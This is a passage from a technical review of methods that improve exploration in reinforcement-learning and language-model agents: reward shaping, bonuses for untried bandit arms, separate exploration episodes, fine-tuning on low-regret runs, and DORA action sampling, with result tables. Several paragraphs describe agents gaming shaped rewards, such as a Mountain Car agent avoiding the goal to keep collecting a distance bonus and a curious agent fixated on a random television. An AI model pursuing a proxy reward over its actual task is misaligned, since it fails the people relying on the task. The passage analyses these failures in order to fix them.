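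In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other. Each step gives a reward of -1, and an episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues first added a bonus for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley. The car got further up early in training, but the trained agent avoided the goal to keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as an ordinary potential removed that incentive but didn't help learning, possibly because the car lost the added reward each time it rolled back. Using the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over training, worked better. This value doesn't fall when the car rolls back, and the agent learned to reach the goal sooner. A person had to find this potential, and the two earlier choices had also looked reasonable.

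### Getting every option tried

Schmied and colleagues compared seven ways of adding exploration to their Gemma models. The simplest, trying every arm once at the start as UCB does, brought the largest improvement. With this start, the 27-billion-parameter model nearly matched UCB without any training on bandits, which suggests that its main weakness was gathering information. The method uses one pull per arm, so ten arms take up a fifth of a 50-pull episode, and with 100 arms the episode would end before the agent had tried them all. Someone also has to list the options in advance, which is easy for coloured buttons but hard for an agent that writes its own search queries.

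They also gave a bonus of 1 during training whenever the model pulled an untried arm. Coverage rose to 70 percent, from 50 percent after ordinary training, and regret fell. If the arms a model skips are typical of the rest, the chance that it never tries the best of ten arms falls from 50 to 30 percent. That is a large improvement, but the model still does much worse than the simple rule of trying each arm once.

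Neither method prevents a model from abandoning an arm too soon. The greedy rule in Chen and colleagues' tests tried every arm in every episode and still had a suffix failure in 16 of the 64 episodes.

The bonus is itself a proxy. In the earlier example, a familiar arm always gives a reward of 0.8 and a new arm gives a fixed reward between 0 and 1. On the last pull, trying the new arm loses 0.3 on average and the information is worthless, but a bonus of 1 turns the loss into a gain of 0.7. An agent trained on this reward would explore until the end. The loss is limited because each arm can earn the bonus only once. Shaping with the number of arms tried as the potential, as described earlier, removes this incentive if the potential returns to zero at the end.

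Bonuses that never run out are riskier. A common one, curiosity, rewards an agent for observations it failed to predict, on the assumption that surprising places are worth visiting. Lidayan and colleagues cite a well-known failure from a 2018 paper by Burda and colleagues, in which an agent with this bonus can get stuck in front of a television that changes channels at random, because the screen is always surprising, and learn nothing useful. Rewarding accurate predictions instead can make an agent sit in front of a blank wall, which is easy to predict.

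Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting curiosity into two potentials. The first is the prediction error of a fixed model, which draws the agent towards unfamiliar places but doesn't keep rewarding it for staying in one place. The second is the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached on a fixed set of test cases. Random channels can't raise that accuracy indefinitely. The designer may update the fixed model and the test cases between batches of training, but not during an episode.

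A bonus for untried options could have the same problem with a language model that writes its own actions. The model can always write a new search query or a slightly different command, so a bonus for new wording would never run out. To prevent this, the program would have to detect when two commands do the same thing.

### Rewarding exploration in separate episodes

A designer can avoid mixing exploration and task rewards by giving each its own episodes. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained language models this way in three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), ScienceWorld (science experiments) and TextCraft (crafting with hidden recipes). For each environment, they listed checkpoints that a good explorer should discover, such as rooms, objects and possible actions. In exploration episodes, the model had no task and was rewarded for the share of checkpoints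 it found. In task episodes, it was rewarded only for success. They used GRPO for both, with five task episodes for every exploration episode.

Ordinary GRPO training on tasks reduced how much of an environment models discovered when given up to 100 steps and no task. Average coverage fell from 22.2 to 12.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28.5 to 18.8 percent for Qwen3-4B. Part of this drop may only mean that the models stopped sooner when they had no task. In ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5-7B took 63 steps before training and 7 afterwards, so the low coverage doesn't prove that the model explores less while working on a task.

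The table gives average task success in percent. In the "after exploring" columns, the model first explores without a task, writes a summary of what it found, and then starts the task with that summary in its prompt.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-7B, after exploring | Qwen3-4B, direct | Qwen3-4B, after exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Tasks only | 68.4 | 67.4 | 73.9 | 73.5 |
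| Exploration only | 39.0 | 43.1 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Both | 70.9 | 73.1 | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Adding exploration episodes to training raised direct success by 2.5 and 3.3 points. The separate exploration stage added a little over 2 more points for models that had trained on exploration but nothing for models trained only on tasks, so extra time in the environment can't explain the benefit. The gains are small and reported without error margins, but training on both tasks and exploration beat training on tasks alone in all six combinations of model and environment.

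The model that had trained only on tasks also behaved differently when it failed. It repeated an action in 63.4 percent of cases and never recovered from an error, while the model with exploration training repeated an action in 24.9 percent of cases and recovered from 20.1 percent of errors. This is the most direct evidence that the exploration episodes changed how the model behaves during a task.

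The method needs a list of checkpoints for every training environment, so the designer must already know what there is to discover, much as the regret-shaped reward requires the hidden averages. The exploration stage also takes time, and too little exploration hurts performance. When Ye and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen3-4B notes from ten steps of exploration, it did worse than with no notes, regardless of which model had explored. Stronger models may not need the training. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5 percent of the checkpoints without it, and its notes raised Qwen3-4B's success by 8.6 points.

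### Training on the model's own best runs

Training a model to copy a good exploration algorithm works when such an algorithm exists. Besides the supervised training of Chen and colleagues, Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 32,000 episodes of UCB play, and it reached about the same regret as UCB. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no algorithm to copy, called Iterative RMFT (regret-minimization fine-tuning). The model plays each training problem several times and is then trained to reproduce the runs with the lowest regret, including the written reasoning. The cycle then repeats with the improved model. Since this requires only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, it also worked on GPT-4o mini, which outsiders can fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface.

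In a bandit, this selection can favour lucky greedy runs. Suppose three arms average 1, 0 and 0. An agent that tries each arm twice and then keeps the best has a regret of 4. An agent that picks an arm at random and never switches has zero regret in a third of its runs. If the program keeps only the runs with the lowest regret, it will choose those lucky runs over every run in which the agent explored.

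In the extreme case, the program samples so many runs that the best one pulls the best arm every time. A model that perfectly imitates the selected runs would choose its first arm at random and then repeat it, however low its rewards, and its average regret would be no better than that of random play.

Park and colleagues calculate regret from the arms' true averages, which removes luck in the payoffs but not luck in the choice of arm. They also allow regret to be calculated from the payoffs actually received. If each run draws its own payoffs with a standard deviation of 1, the total for a 25-pull run varies by about 5 through chance, which is more than the reward that careful exploration gives up in the example.

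Their theoretical result doesn't rule this problem out, because it applies to a simplified setting in which the agent never needs to explore. After each round, the agent sees the reward every option would have given. The result shows that, in this setting, imitating the choices that were best in hindsight produces a known algorithm with low regret.

The bandit experiments gave weak evidence of improvement. Training used three arms and 25 pulls, and the tests were longer. The p-values compare the whole distribution of final regret before and after training.

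| Model | Pulls in test | Worst regret before | Worst regret after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 194.8 | 172.4 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 228.4 | 186.7 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 173.1 | 143.9 | 0.089 |

The worst run improved for all three models, but for at least the two open models, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. In three tests of GPT-4o mini where the arms' averages drifted, the rate of suffix failures near the end of the run stayed the same in one, rose from 18 to 22 percent in another and fell from 32 to 18 percent in the third.

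The extreme outcome didn't occur, as after training Gemma and Qwen3 had fewer suffix failures early in the run than before. GPT-4o mini began with the opposite fault of spreading its pulls too evenly, so selecting greedier runs would have helped it at first. In one example that Park and colleagues present as an improvement, the trained model explores less in round 95 than the untrained one. Counting the selected runs that never tried two of the three arms would show how much of the training data came from luck.

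### Changing the choices without training

*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and alters how a program picks the model's actions. Raising the temperature varies individual tokens, which may reword the same action or produce an invalid one. DORA has the model list 20 candidate actions at once and removes those already used in the same situation. It then scores each remaining candidate by the probability the model assigns to its tokens, with a deduction if some tokens are much less probable than others. The program picks action a with probability proportional to exp(λs_a), where s_a is the action's score. The choice is almost random when λ is near zero and nearly always the top candidate when λ is large.

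For bandits, λ rises from 0 to 40 over the run. The test used Llama 3.1 8B on a five-armed bandit for 500 pulls. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. Each language-model result is an average over 20 runs.

| Method | Best arm chosen | Suffix failure at pull 250 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, temperature 0 | 10.0% | 90% | 90.0 |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 13.1% | 85% | 86.9 |
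| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 67.5% | 0% | 34.6 |
| Llama with DORA | 70.3% | 0% | 28.7 |
| Greedy rule | 51.5% | 46.5% | 48.5 |
| UCB | 82.4% | 1.1% | 17.6 |

The results at temperature 0 are what we would expect if the model had pulled the best arm every time in two runs and never in the other 18. DORA and a temperature of 1.5 both clearly prevent this, but with only 20 runs, the difference between them is uncertain.

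Much of DORA's exploration in this test comes from the schedule its designers chose. With five candidates, the highest-scoring arm has at most about a 28 percent chance of being picked at pull 100 and an 84 percent chance at pull 250, so the model chooses almost at random for the first fifth of the run. Setting the schedule also requires knowing how long the run will be. The scores measure the model's confidence in an action, so if the model is confidently wrong, a high λ will make it commit to the wrong arm.

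In text games, where no fixed schedule fits, the model decides at each step whether to explore and which λ to use. Gurjar and colleagues tested four models on five sets of games. In TextWorld, where the agent finds and prepares ingredients, DORA beat the best prompting method for every model. Qwen 2.5 7B, for instance, scored 45.4 percent with DORA and 31.4 percent with the best prompting method. DORA also had the highest score for every model in ScienceWorld. In Jericho, a set of long adventure games, at least one prompting method beat DORA for every model. In ALFWorld, the three smaller models each scored 2.8 percent with DORA, which corresponds to one success in 36 attempts.

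DORA also helped agents get out of loops, in which they repeat the same action in the same situation. In TextWorld, Llama 3.1 8B entered 185 loops with DORA and recovered from 19.5 percent of them. With the prompting methods, the model entered more than 600 and recovered from at most 3.6 percent. Picking at random from the same candidate lists did much worse, so the scoring contributes to the result. DORA uses about twice as many tokens as a prompt that simply asks the model to explore, and it needs access to token probabilities, which most closed models don't provide.

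### Choosing a remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best policy for the shaped reward explores less than the best policy for the raw payoffs | Division by each instance's range | Divide by one constant for the whole family | Follows from algebra; Chen and colleagues didn't train with it |
| The agent keeps collecting a bonus and neglects its task | The bonus never runs out | Turn the bonus into a potential over the agent's history | Proofs, plus small experiments by Lidayan and colleagues |
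| The agent never tries some options | The model rarely chooses unfamiliar options by itself | Try each option once, or pay a bonus for untried ones in training | Large effect in one study of short bandits, by Schmied and colleagues |
| The agent abandons a good arm after bad luck | Training contains few examples of returning to a neglected arm, or its horizon is too short | Supervised training on UCB's calculations, or a longer horizon | Supervised models explored about as much as UCB in familiar bandits; Chen and colleagues didn't test a longer horizon |
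| The agent explores badly and no good algorithm exists to copy | The model has no practice with such decisions | Train on its own low-regret runs | Weak in bandits; may select lucky greedy runs |
| The agent repeats failed actions in unfamiliar environments | Training rewards only success at the task | Add exploration episodes with their own reward | Small but consistent gains in one study, by Ye and colleagues |
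| The agent gets stuck in loops and retraining isn't possible | The model keeps choosing its most probable action | Generate and score several different actions, as DORA does | Fewer loops in three sets of games; mixed effect on scores |
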